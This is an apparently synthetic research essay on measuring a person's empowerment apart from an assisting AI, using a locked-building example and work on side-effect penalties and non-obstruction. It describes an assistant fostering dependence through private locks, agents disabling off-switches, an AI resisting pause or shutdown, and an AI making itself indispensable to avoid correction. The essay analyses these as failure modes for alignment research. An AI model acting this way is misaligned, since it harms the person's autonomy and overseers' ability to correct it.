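# Counterfactual baselines for measuring a person's empowerment apart from an assisting AI

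## Empowerment and why an assistant inflates it

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions control what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed it as a general-purpose goal for artificial creatures. They noticed that living things pursue very different goods, such as sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person, but that each good brings more options. Their measure quantifies those options without specifying any particular good.

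In later work, an AI assistant acts to increase the empowerment of the person it is helping, rather than its own. This is attractive because the assistant does not have to work out what the person wants, which is difficult and can cause harm if done wrong. It only has to leave them able to bring about more outcomes.

A person also acts through her assistant, so when it carries out her requests, its abilities count toward her empowerment score. The score is the same whether or not she could have managed alone. An assistant that learns to raise the score can therefore gain by making her depend on it. Ways of correcting the score differ mainly in their baseline, an imagined situation in which the assistant is, for instance, absent or replaced by a plain tool. Some compute the person's empowerment in the baseline situation, and others compare her actual empowerment with the baseline. How well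 a baseline works depends on details of the definition.

### Bits, channels and control

The definition uses two quantities from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Picture a sender who chooses a signal X and a receiver who gets a signal Y, perhaps garbled on the way. The mutual information between them is the number of bits that Y tells the receiver about X, on average:

I(X; Y) = the average of log₂ ( p(y | x) / p(y) )

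Here p(y | x) is the chance that y arrives when the sender has chosen x, and p(y) is the overall chance that y arrives, given how often the sender chooses each signal. If the choice of signal doesn't affect what arrives, the two chances are equal, so their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

A light switch wired to a lamp at the far end of a corridor is a channel of this kind. If someone sets the switch each day by tossing a coin, anyone who looks at the lamp learns the switch's position, which is 1 bit. If the wire is broken, they learn 0 bits. If the wire works but the user habitually turns the lamp on nine days in ten, an observer learns only about 0.47 bits a day, because they could already guess the position most of the time. The wire works as well as it did with the coin tosses, so the lower figure reflects the user's routine.

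Channel capacity doesn't depend on the routine. It is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing signals could achieve. For a working lamp, it is 1 bit no matter who uses the switch. It falls only if the channel gets worse. For example, a fault that makes the lamp do the opposite of the switch one time in ten lowers capacity to about 0.53 bits.

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to the state of the world some steps later:

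empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is a sequence of actions, S′ is the later state, and p(a) is any rule, including a random one, for choosing among sequences. Klyubin and colleagues took S′ to be what the agent's sensors register, so influence the agent could never detect does not count. Papers on assistants mostly use the state of the world instead. Whoever computes empowerment chooses the number of steps, or horizon.

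The maximizing rule is used only to score a situation, and nobody has to follow it. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, describe an agent at the top of a cliff. Being able to jump adds to its empowerment, so it may prefer to stand there, but it will not jump, because it would have few options at the bottom.

When every course of action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) note in their introduction to the subject. Because the action determines the outcome, the mutual information between them equals the observer's uncertainty about the outcome before learning the action. With k possible outcomes, that uncertainty is greatest when all k are equally likely, and it is then log₂ k bits. The agent can make them equally likely by picking one course of action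 for each outcome and choosing among those at random with equal probability. Four reachable outcomes therefore give 2 bits, thirty-two give 5 bits, and each doubling adds one bit.

Empowerment counts different routes to the same outcome only once. If all that matters is which page of a book lies open, turning the page with the left hand or the right makes no difference. An outcome is also "reachable at will" only if the agent can choose it. A lottery that sends someone to one of thirty-two rooms gives her 0 bits of empowerment, because the room she ends up in doesn't depend on anything she did.

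Effective empowerment is calculated from the person's actual behaviour, instead of taking the maximum over all possible behaviour. Someone who can reach four rooms has 2 bits of empowerment by the maximum. If she spends 70% of her trips on one room and 10% on each of the others, her effective empowerment is about 1.36 bits. If she always goes to the same room, it is 0, even though she can still reach all four. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls the maximum "potential" empowerment and illustrates the difference with a hiker. A hiker on a summit with trails leading off in every direction has high potential empowerment, and one who walks down different trails on different days has high effective empowerment.

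The effective version is practical because one can estimate it from records of what people do, while the maximum ranges over behaviour that nobody has observed. But *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) points out that a person who follows a fixed plan towards one goal generates no information by her actions once an observer knows the goal. A high score therefore requires some randomness in her actions, which is of little use to a determined person.

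### The assistant inside the channel

The 2005 paper divides the world into the agent's sensor, its actuator, and R, the "rest of the system". R is the channel, and it includes everything between an action and its later effect, from the agent's own limbs to the floor and the wiring. If the agent is a person with a helpful robot, the robot is also part of R. Salge and Polani likewise describe the robot as part of the external component of the human's perception-action loop.

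Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write the same thing as an equation. Let s be the current state, a_h the person's action, a_r the robot's action, and π the robot's policy, a rule that fixes how likely it is to take each action in each state. The channel from the person's action to the next state s′ is then

p(s′ | s, a_h) = Σ over a_r of π(a_r | s) · P(s′ | s, a_h, a_r)

P describes how the world responds to both actions together. The sum averages over the robot's actions, weighting each by its probability under the policy. The result can be treated as an ordinary environment with one agent, the person, where the robot's policy is part of her surroundings. The capacity of that environment is her assisted empowerment, w, which is her empowerment while the assistant keeps acting as it does.

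A request enters this calculation through the state. In the equation, the assistant responds to the state s and not to the person's simultaneous action, so a request takes at least one step to have an effect. Suppose she asks for a door to be opened. Her request becomes part of the state, the assistant opens the door at the next step, and she walks through at the step after that. Over a horizon of three or more steps, "ask, wait, walk" therefore gets her into the room beyond as reliably as "unlock, push, walk" would if she had a key.

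Swapping her key for an assistant that opens the door on request, or the reverse, doesn't change w, provided that the assistant is as reliable as the key and the horizon is long enough for both. The inflation arises entirely because w counts what the assistant does on request as her control, without recording whether she had, has or could get another way of doing it. The assistant therefore loses no points for taking away her key, as long as it opens the door when she asks. If taking away the key somehow lets the assistant open more doors, it gains points.

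It is still reasonable for w to include the assistant's help. Someone in a powered wheelchair controls more of the world than she would without it, and a measure of empowerment should reflect that. Salge and Polani rightly present the effect as a benefit, writing that a robot that responds consistently to what a human does "effectively extends the human's empowerment in the world". But using w as a training target for the system whose help it includes creates a problem, because the system can influence how much help the person needs.

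Capacity also counts outcomes regardless of whether anyone wants them, a weakness separate from dependence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with four goals a person might hold and seven switches that serve none of them. The robot can free the switches and block the goals, or free the goals and freeze the switches. Over three steps, the switches give the person 9 bits of capacity, since she has eight choices at each step: flipping any one of the seven switches or none. The goals give her about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximizes capacity therefore frees the switches and blocks the goals, leaving her unable to attain anything she might want, even though the other arrangement would let her attain every goal. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham have proposed a rival metric that scores how likely a person would be to attain each of many candidate goals. When the outcomes are about equally desirable,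 as rooms in a building might be, this weakness matters much less and dependence is the remaining problem.

### What the published objectives take the assistant to be doing

Computing a person's empowerment over the next several steps requires an assumption about what the assistant does during those steps. It might stand still, carry on as usual, or be left out of the calculation. The papers seldom discuss this choice at length, but it is usually visible in their equations.

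Salge and Polani wanted a replacement for Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics that would not require a robot to understand words such as "harm". They proposed that the robot keep three quantities high: its own empowerment, the human's empowerment, and the influence of the human's actions on what the robot senses. Their formula defines empowerment as the channel capacity from an agent's action to its later sensor reading, given r, the state of everything outside the agent. For the human, r includes the robot, so the human's score depends on how the robot's predictive model assumes the robot will behave. In one simulation, a laser beam bars a person's way across a room, and the robot can block the beam with its body without being harmed. Salge and Polani mapped the human's empowerment for each place where the robot might stand, and the highest values were where its body blocked the beam. The person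 has this extra freedom only while the robot stays there, but it is all counted in her score. Salge and Polani warn that the score is limited by how far ahead the robot computes. A robot that computes a few steps ahead will stop a person from falling into a pit, but it will miss harms and benefits that take longer to arrive.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, brought the idea to real users, by their own account for the first time. AvE stands for "assistance via empowerment", and its assistant learns from the reward

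R(s_a, s_h) = R_original(s_a, s_h) + c · E_human(s_h)

where s_a and s_h are the states of the assistant and the human, R_original covers general matters such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the empowerment term. That term has a single argument, the human's state. The assistant's policy does not appear in it. On the plainest reading a door that the assistant has already opened raises the reward, while its readiness to open one later adds nothing, which fits the authors' description of an assistant that clears a path and leaves the walking to the person. Their practice is harder to pin down. In a grid world where heavy blocks trap a simulated human, they counted the distinct end positions of the human and of the blocks over 1,000 sampled trajectories, although only the assistant can move a block. That suggests some motion by the assistant within the count. For their study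 with people they gave up on capacity as too slow to compute and used a proxy, the spread of final positions over ten random trajectories.

The AvE results show that an assistant can help a person without inferring their goal. With the simulated human boxed in at the centre of the grid, the empowerment assistant freed it to reach its goal in all 100 trials. An assistant that tried to infer the goal from a long list of candidates succeeded in half, because it sometimes pushed a block onto the goal. When goal inference worked, it was quicker, averaging about 2.3 steps against 4.8. In the human study, twenty people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing site, with a software copilot that could change their commands. Successful landings rose from 17% with an ordinary copilot to 33% with one whose reward included the empowerment proxy. When the weight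 c was too high, however, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because the proxy rewards only having many places the craft could go.

The assistant's policy enters the formula openly in Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. Their objective is effective empowerment:

E(π_H, π_R) = the expected value of Σ γᵗ · I(a_H at time t; s⁺ | the state at time t)

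Here π_H and π_R are the policies of the human and the robot, a_H is the human's action, γ is a discount that gives later steps less weight, and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps ahead. Both policies generate s⁺, so the measure explicitly assumes that the person and the assistant keep following their current policies. To estimate the quantity in large worlds, the method trains a neural network to produce successor representations, which are learned summaries of which states tend to follow from which. One summary includes the human's current action and another leaves it out, and the difference between their predictions shows how much the action mattered.

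In the cooking game Overcooked, an assistant trained this way learned to wait until the simulated cook put an onion in a pot and then add one of its own. The cook's action now had a larger effect, but the extra effect came from the assistant. On the game's cramped-kitchen layout, the pair scored 91, compared with 69 with a helper that moved at random and 5 with AvE. The paper also proves that over long horizons, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on a person's average expected reward, if her possible goals are spread evenly over all states and she can reach every state. This bound applies only to the reward she earns while working with this assistant, not to what she could earn after it leaves. The experiments involved no real people.

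*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the newest of these objectives to language models. It treats writing a program as the environment. The state is the text so far, the assistant suggests a continuation, and the programmer accepts or rejects it and then types something. Effective empowerment is defined here as the information that the programmer's next piece of text carries about the text still to come. This cannot exceed the entropy, or unpredictability, of that next piece, which a language model can estimate with little computation. The paper's method, Empower, cuts existing programs at random points and finds the longest continuation to which the model assigns a probability above a threshold. It then trains the assistant to suggest that continuation and stop, so that the assistant writes the boilerplate and leaves the first real decision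 to the programmer.

Empower's score leaves out the assistant's policy. Its training signal comes from finished text written without an assistant, and it assumes that the person would accept what she actually wrote. This partly guards against inflated scores, because the assistant cannot raise the score by changing text that is already fixed. But the method treats text that a language model can easily predict as text the programmer could have written unaided. That is reasonable for an expert, but a beginner may be unable to write even the routine parts, and the method then counts the assistant's skill as hers. The training data do not help settle this, because the "human" texts were another language model's attempts (Gemma-3-27B-it) at 4,138 programming-contest questions.

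Eighteen people took part in the double-blind user study. Each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was a small language model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained, capped |
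|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of the 18 participants, 14 preferred Empower (p = 0.015), and the differences in acceptance and deletion are also statistically significant. Participants were more evenly split on which assistant's suggestions were more relevant, with 61% choosing Empower, which could easily be chance. So people liked an assistant that made suggestions less often and ended them sooner. This is decent evidence that the objective produces a less intrusive helper, at least for short contest problems. It isn't evidence that the assistant increases or reduces dependence, because participants worked unaided only before using the assistants,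 on the same problem, and the study did not measure what they could do alone afterwards.

### A building with locked doors

A small example lets us compare scores exactly. A person is in a building with 32 rooms and can reach four of them on her own, including the one she is in. An assistant with her may take any of five courses of action.

The assistant may idle, which leaves her with the four rooms she can already reach. It may serve by opening doors whenever she asks, which brings her total to 16 rooms because it can work only some of the building's old locks. It may teach her how some of the locks work, hand over the keys and then stand back, which leaves her with eight rooms. It may lock in by fitting new locks that only it can work on every door, including the doors she used to open herself. She can then reach all 32 rooms, because it opens any door when she asks. Or it may standardize,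 in which case it also fits new locks on every door and opens them on request, but the locks follow a common pattern that any ordinary door-opener can work.

The doors never jam and the assistant never mishears, so each course of action has one certain result and the counting rule applies. The horizon is long enough for her to ask for any door and walk to any room, so her assisted empowerment is the logarithm of the number of rooms.

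| What the assistant does | Rooms she can reach with it | Assisted empowerment w |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 4 | 2 bits |
| Serve | 16 | 4 bits |
| Teach | 8 | 3 bits |
| Lock in | 32 | 5 bits |
| Standardize | 32 | 5 bits |

Lock-in ties for the highest score on w. An assistant that learns by trial and error to increase w will settle on fitting new locks to every door, because that scores higher than not fitting them. It can do this without ill will or any concept of dependence. Whether it fits private or common locks is a matter of chance, because w is 5 bits either way.

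Teaching scores one bit less than service, and combining the two would not raise the score. If the eight rooms she has keys for are among the sixteen the assistant can open, teaching and serving her together still come to 16 rooms, or 4 bits, the same as service alone. Under this score, teaching someone to do what the assistant already does for her adds nothing.

Lock-in scores higher than plain service here because the assistant can't work all the old locks. If it could, plain service would also reach 32 rooms and score 5 bits. Replacing the locks would then leave the score unchanged, and a small side benefit such as quicker opening would be enough to make the assistant replace them. So w at best scores lock-in and service equally, and it scores lock-in higher whenever locking her out of her own routes widens what the assistant can deliver.

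Switching to effective empowerment solves only part of the problem. Suppose she keeps to her four old rooms and visits them equally often. Her effective empowerment is 2 bits whether the assistant idles or locks in, even though in the second case she can no longer leave the room without asking. The assistant no longer gets extra reward for the 28 rooms she ignores, but it still is not penalized for taking control of the four she uses. If she starts visiting more rooms because more doors now open for her, the assistant gets the extra reward again.

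A baseline has to add the missing facts to the calculation. One option is to remove the assistant and compute her empowerment in the building as the assistant has left it, with nobody to answer her requests. Another is to compute the score as though the assistant followed a fixed default policy, much as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures a bystander's loss of empowerment against a reference assistant policy. A third is to replace the assistant with a generic tool, such as an ordinary door-opener, and count the rooms she can reach with it. A fourth is to keep the assistant in the calculation but include some chance that it stops answering.

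## Removing the assistant

The most direct correction is to ask what the person could do if the assistant were absent. This could mean that the assistant was never built, that it disappears now after working in her building for a year, or that it misses one turn and then carries on. Her empowerment can differ by several bits between these cases, so a definition has to specify which one applies.

### Never built, removed now, paused for one step

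Write E(s; π) for her empowerment starting from state s, if the assistant follows policy π from then on, and ∅ for doing nothing. Suppose the assistant started work at time 0. The world is now in state s_t, and it would be in state s_t⁰ if the assistant had done nothing since time 0. Then:

- assisted: w = E(s_t; π)
- removed now: r = E(s_t; ∅)
- never built: n = E(s_t⁰; ∅)
- paused for one step: q = E(s_t; ∅ once, then π)

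Both r and n leave her without help from now on. Under r, the assistant's past work in the building stays in place, whether that is a key in her pocket or a lock she cannot open, while under n the assistant never did that work. The pause keeps the past work and delays future help by one step.

These ideas come from research on side effects, the unnecessary changes that an AI makes to its surroundings while doing a job. The usual remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward for the job:

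reward = task reward − β · d(actual state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the two states differ and β sets the weight of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) treats the baseline state and d as separate design choices, and traces several kinds of bad behaviour to the baseline alone. One possible baseline is the state in which the agent started. The inaction baseline, s_t⁰, is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state it would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

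In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) used a stricter version of inaction, in which the AI is never switched on. To make this possible, they imagined the switch-on signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note that an AI that was never deployed differs slightly from one that does nothing, because an AI's mere presence can affect the world. A person who sees a robot by the door may leave her keys at home, even if the robot never moves.

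*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline. At each step, its penalty adds up how much acting, rather than doing nothing, changes the agent's ability to pursue each of a set of auxiliary goals. The calculation assumes that the agent does nothing for only one step and then acts again. Turner and colleagues point out the weakness of this with an example in which an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. If it skips the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it immediately counts as a change of just 1. Compared with actual shutdown, the change would be 250 at the discount used in their experiments.

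Measuring a person's empowerment raises the same problem. If the assistant in the building misses one turn, she repeats her request and waits a little longer. As long as the horizon has at least one spare step, q equals w for every course of action, including lock-in, where both are 5 bits. We therefore learn nothing about her dependence on the assistant from a pause followed by normal service.

The remedy in the side-effects literature is the inaction rollout, in which the agent keeps doing nothing after the step being evaluated. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call the resulting comparison the future inaction baseline. For a person, it measures how much each of the assistant's actions changes r. Suppose the assistant fits its private locks to her three doors one at a time. Her unaided empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1.58, then to 1, then to 0. The losses of 0.42, 0.58 and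 1 bit add up to the full 2 bits, so splitting the work into small stages doesn't hide the loss. But a rule that permits small losses at each step could still allow a slow decline, such as a skill fading from disuse.

The length of the rollout also matters. If a new lock opens for her for ten days and then only for the assistant, a one-day rollout would miss the change. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later time, while Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to those further in the future.

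### Scoring a level or a difference

Researchers can use these figures directly as scores or subtract one from another. In the building example, n, the figure for the case where the assistant was never built, is 2 bits because the person could reach four rooms at the start.

| | Assisted w | Unaided r | Dependence gap w − r | Assisted minus never built, w − n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
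| Serve | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Teach | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Lock in | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Standardize | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

If the assistant disappears after serving her, she is back to her original four rooms, but if it disappears after teaching her, she keeps the keys to eight. After lock-in, she cannot leave the room she is in. She cannot leave after standardizing either, because she isn't holding a door-opener.

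An assistant that maximizes r will therefore teach her, and it has no reason to install locks she can't open. This is the main attraction of the removed-now baseline. The drawback is that the assistant could open twelve more rooms for her every day for years and score no higher than if it had done nothing. If she would learn faster by struggling with a lock herself, refusing to help would score higher than helping.

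Maximizing the dependence gap w − r is worse than maximizing w, although the gap seems a sensible measure of how useful an assistant is. The gap is what she can do with the assistant minus what she can do without it, so an assistant can widen it by adding to what she can do with help or by reducing what she can do alone. Lock-in does both and scores 5 bits. Teaching scores 0 because it adds as much to r as to w. Minimizing the gap avoids rewarding lock-in, but then idling ties with teaching, and honest service scores worse than either. Subtracting the whole gap from assisted empowerment gives r again, since w − (w − r) = r.

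Subtracting n has no effect on the assistant's choices. The world in which the assistant never acted stays the same whatever the assistant does, so n is the same for all its options, and w − n differs between any two options by exactly as much as w does. In the table, the last column is the first column minus 2. The assistant's choices are also unaffected when the outcomes are uncertain and the score is an average, and when the score adds up over time, because n may change from month to month but not in response to anything the assistant does. Likewise, r − n ranks the options just as r does.

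The never-built figure, n, can still serve as a threshold. One could require that the assistant never leave her unaided empowerment below n, and let it maximize w within that limit. Idling, serving and teaching meet this condition, while lock-in and standardizing fail it. Serving then wins with 4 bits, though maximizing w or r alone would not select it. The condition also accounts for learning that the assistant prevented. If she would have found keys to two more rooms in her first year alone, n rises to log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. An assistant whose service kept her from looking for those keys leaves her with 2 bits and fails the condition.

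But a threshold doesn't protect the options a person has beyond it. The assistant could teach her to reach eight rooms and later take back the extra keys. The never-built world also becomes harder to estimate as time passes. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election, and the choice of apricots over biscuits decides who wins. Nobody can calculate what a person's options would have been after five years of such accidents. By contrast, one can check an estimate of r by switching the assistant off, unless that is unsafe, as it would be in a self-driving car halfway round a bend.

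The value of r also depends on what is removed along with the assistant. Suppose the assistant fits private locks throughout the building, then builds a second robot to work them. If "the assistant" means only the original machine, she can still reach all 32 rooms after its removal and r is 5 bits, though she is just as dependent as before. Naiff and Goel describe a related loophole in impact penalties, where an agent that must not gain power builds another agent whose power the penalty doesn't count. A workable definition of "the assistant" has to include any of its creations that act as assistants themselves, but not the keys, notes and tools that she can use on her own. It won't always be obvious whether something is a tool or an assistant.

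Scoring r rather than w also changes the assistant's incentives around being switched off. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes training an AI to increase people's ability to attain a wide variety of goals, and lists as a possible consequence that the AI may sometimes refuse to be destroyed or even paused. This could happen under w. Once the assistant has locked her in, switching it off takes her from 5 bits to 0, so an assistant that maximizes her assisted empowerment over time has a strong reason to stay on. Her unaided empowerment doesn't drop when the assistant is switched off, because r already assumes its absence. An assistant with more to teach her would still score higher by staying on, but it would gain nothing by making its removal harmful to her.

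### Interference and offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues tested the side-effects baselines in small grid worlds, each built to provoke a particular kind of bad behaviour. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent must reach a goal square, and can do so just as quickly without touching the sushi. When its penalty depended on how many of the options available at the start had disappeared, the agent took the dish off the belt, because a person eating the sushi would change the world irreversibly. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. With either inaction baseline, the agent left the sushi alone, because the person would also have eaten it if the agent had done nothing.

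*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) formally defines an interference incentive. The extra score creates this incentive if, without the reward for the task, some course of action earns more than the default, such as doing nothing.

By this definition, almost anything an assistant does to raise a person's empowerment is interference. Teaching, for example, does better on r than idling. The 2018 paper says that maximizing empowerment would invite interference, and that it is unclear how to define an empowerment measure that avoids this. It was discussing the agent's own empowerment, but the same difficulty arises with a person's. An assistant is supposed to make a difference, so the definition cannot separate the help the person wants from meddling.

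Meddling is still a risk, because people often give up options on purpose. Suppose she decides to brick up the coldest of her four rooms. Her unaided empowerment would fall from 2 bits to 1.58, so an assistant that maximizes r has an incentive to hide the bricks. It would also have an incentive to stop her from lending out a key or eating the last of the food. A never-built threshold doesn't add to this problem, because she would have bricked up the room even if the assistant had never been built. That makes n fall along with r, so the assistant can let her do it without failing the condition.

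The 2020 paper removes interference incentives by giving credit only for what the agent could achieve from both the actual state and the state the default policy would have produced. In a deterministic world, this means taking the smaller of the two values for each possible future task. The paper proves that no course of action then scores higher than the default. In the building, the equivalent rule would count only rooms that she can reach alone now and could also have reached if the assistant had never acted. Teaching would earn credit for four rooms, the same as idling. This is fine for a penalty added to a separate reward for doing a job, but if it were an assistant's only objective, no action could score higher than doing nothing.

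Offsetting occurs when an agent undoes its own work to return to the baseline. In another of the grid worlds, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation from the inaction baseline. In several of the experiments with that baseline, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. It did not do this with the stepwise baseline, because each action then incurs a penalty only once, when the agent takes it.

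An assistant could do the same with her keys. Suppose it earns a one-off reward for completing a course of lessons, and receives a penalty at every step equal to the absolute difference between r and n. After the lessons, r is 3 bits and n is still 2, so the penalty is 1 bit per step until the assistant takes the keys back. Penalizing only shortfalls of r below n removes this incentive.

Turner and colleagues had a good reason to penalize increases as well as decreases. Their penalty applies to the agent's own abilities, which might increase because the agent has avoided being switched off. The 2018 experiments support this reasoning. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for decreases disabled their off-switch, while agents penalized for changes in either direction left it alone. The case for penalizing increases is much weaker when the quantity is a person's unaided ability,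 because an increase is usually what everyone wants.

Sometimes the agent ought to undo what it has done. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent leaves the house to go shopping, and if it doesn't close the door, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty counts the broken vase against the agent when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is what would happen by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Something similar could happen if the assistant pushed a cupboard in front of one of her doors while moving furniture. A stepwise penalty on losses would apply once, for 0.42 bits, and the assistant could then leave the cupboard there forever without further penalty. A penalty measured against n would continue until the assistant cleared the door.

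Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is an unsolved problem, because the existing baselines either remove all incentive to undo things or encourage harmful and useful undoing alike. Naiff and Goel add that reversing old changes can hurt people who have since made decisions based on them. For instance, a year after the assistant standardizes the locks, she may have bought a door-opener and thrown away her old keys. Putting back the old locks would make the building look more like it does in the world where the assistant was never built, but it would shut her in. This is a reason to compare what she can do in the two worlds rather than how similar they look.

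### When one option replaces another

A total in bits can stay the same while the options it measures change. Suppose the assistant takes away her keys to three rooms and gives her keys to three different rooms. She can still reach four rooms, counting the one she is in, so r is still 2 bits. But she may have lost a great deal if one of the rooms she can no longer enter was her office.

Krakovna and colleagues raise this problem in the 2018 paper, where it is their reason for not simply penalizing a fall in empowerment. An agent that replaced the sushi with a vase might leave empowerment unchanged and pay nothing for destroying the sushi. Their alternative, relative reachability, compares the options one at a time:

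d = (1/|S|) · Σ over x of max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

S is the set of all states, s is the current state and s′ is the baseline state. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x, lower if the journey takes longer, and 0 if x is out of reach. Because the formula leaves out gains, a new option can't offset a lost one.

To use this for dependence, R has to describe what the person can reach by her own actions with the assistant gone. If we ignore travel time and take the 32 rooms as the states, the penalty is 3/32 for both the exchange of keys and lock-in, and zero for teaching, serving and idling. R must cover only her own actions because, as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* argues, measures of this kind can miss a loss of control when a state remains accessible only through what someone else does. This is her position after lock-in,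 when every room is accessible as long as the assistant is willing.

Relative reachability gives no credit for teaching, since it counts only losses. It can limit what the assistant takes away, but the assistant needs some other reason to help her. It also gives every room the same weight, although the 2018 paper suggests learning different weights from people's feedback.

### Non-obstruction

Alex Turner, the first author of *Conservative Agency*, later proposed a test that also works option by option, but with goals in place of states. An AI is non-obstructive if switching it on doesn't lower the person's prospects for any goal in some broad set. For each goal P in the set,

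V_P(AI on) ≥ V_P(AI off)

where V_P is how well she can expect to do at P if she tries to achieve it. The test doesn't require knowing which goal is really hers. Turner offered it as an explanation of why people want AI systems that they can correct.

"Off" here means that nobody switched the AI on, so this is a never-built baseline. It can fail to rule out dependence. Suppose the goals are to reach each of the 32 rooms. Without the assistant, she can reach four of them. After lock-in she can reach all 32 by asking, so she is no worse off for any goal and lock-in passes the non-obstruction test. It fails only if the set includes goals such as "get to the office without asking anyone". The choice of goals therefore determines whether non-obstruction rules out dependence.

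Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, formally defined the idea. In their model, the AI acts first, the person decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the AI then decides whether to obey. Shutdown also covers any other agents the AI has created. An AI is non-obstructive if, for each of a set of changes to the person's values and to how she acts on them, she can expect to do at least as well as if the AI had shut down. Because the AI acts before any shutdown, the baseline removes it only from that point on.

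They prove that, as long as the change in values doesn't make her less watchful, an AI is non-obstructive exactly when it meets two conditions. It must be obedient, meaning it is certain to shut down when she asks. It must also ensure that she is vigilant, meaning she asks whenever she would be better off with it shut down. The result partly confirms Michael Dennis's conjecture that being correctable might be the only way to be non-obstructive.

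Carey and Everitt also point out that an AI can satisfy both conditions by making itself indispensable, which is the loophole that matters most here. Once the assistant has fitted its private locks, shutting it down would confine her to a single room. She is better off with it running, so a vigilant person never asks it to stop, and it never has to act on its promise to obey.

Carey and Everitt close the loophole by adding a condition called caution, which requires that her expected utility if the AI shuts down be no worse than a neutral level. If neutral means the four rooms she could reach at the start, and utility depends on the number of rooms, caution requires r ≥ n, which lock-in fails. So in the building, the protection against dependence comes from caution alone, not from non-obstruction. Caution is hard to apply directly because it depends on what the person truly values, but Carey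 and Everitt suggest that penalties from the side-effects literature could approximate it.

Critics also object that non-obstruction can forbid good tradeoffs. Suppose the assistant could rearrange the corridors to make 31 rooms much quicker to reach and one slightly slower. The test rules this out because her prospects for one goal fall. The test can also discourage honest advice. If she is heading for the archive but might really want the library, the assistant may know a route that is nearly as good for the archive and far better for the library. Telling her about it could slightly lower her prospects for the archive, which the test counts as obstruction.

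The trouble gets worse if the person makes mistakes when left to herself. Without the AI, she might hurriedly commit the whole building to one purpose, which would give her excellent prospects for that purpose and poor ones for the rest. A non-obstructive AI has to match those excellent prospects, even if it must close off other possibilities before she has had time to think. If we instead assume that she would pursue every goal skilfully, the AI could count as non-obstructive while leaving her in a situation that only a very skilful person could handle.

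A small tolerance deals with the milder cases. The test might require, say, that she keep 98% of her prospects for each goal, which would allow many good trades and some time for reflection. It wouldn't help when a good trade involves a large loss on one goal. These criticisms are strong objections to making non-obstruction a strict rule for an AI. They are weaker objections to Turner's explanation of why people want to be able to correct an AI, because that explanation doesn't need the test to get every case right.

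### If she would switch on another one

All these comparisons assume that she goes without an assistant. But someone whose assistant fails to start will probably restart it or get another of the same model. Armstrong and Levinstein concede in a footnote that if the signal to their AI were blocked, people would likely just try turning it on again.

The comparison is uninformative if the calculation includes a copy of the assistant. If the assistant is removed now and the person can start an identical one a minute later that can work the same locks, r equals w and the dependence gap is zero, whatever the assistant has done. The never-built world has the same problem, because it now contains a copy that has done all the same things. If that copy compares itself with a world where it didn't start, that world contains a third assistant, and so on. The sequence ends only when she gives up restarting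 and manages by herself, and the baseline then describes someone who has wasted time on a series of failed starts.

The quantity r measures what she can do without the assistant, and it is legitimate to fix the terms of that question in advance. The objection would be serious if r were instead meant to forecast her life after the assistant breaks down. A copy of the assistant is also a poor safeguard, because it has the same owner and the same faults, and withdrawing the product or raising its price would affect every copy at once. So it makes sense to imagine removing the whole product line and ask what she could do by her own means within a set time, such as a month.

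The objection is much stronger when the replacement is something different. After standardization, any ordinary door-opener would let her go anywhere in the building, yet r is 0 bits, the same as for lock-in. The removed-now baseline therefore makes her look far more dependent than she is, and correcting this requires a baseline in which she has a generic tool.

### Time to adapt

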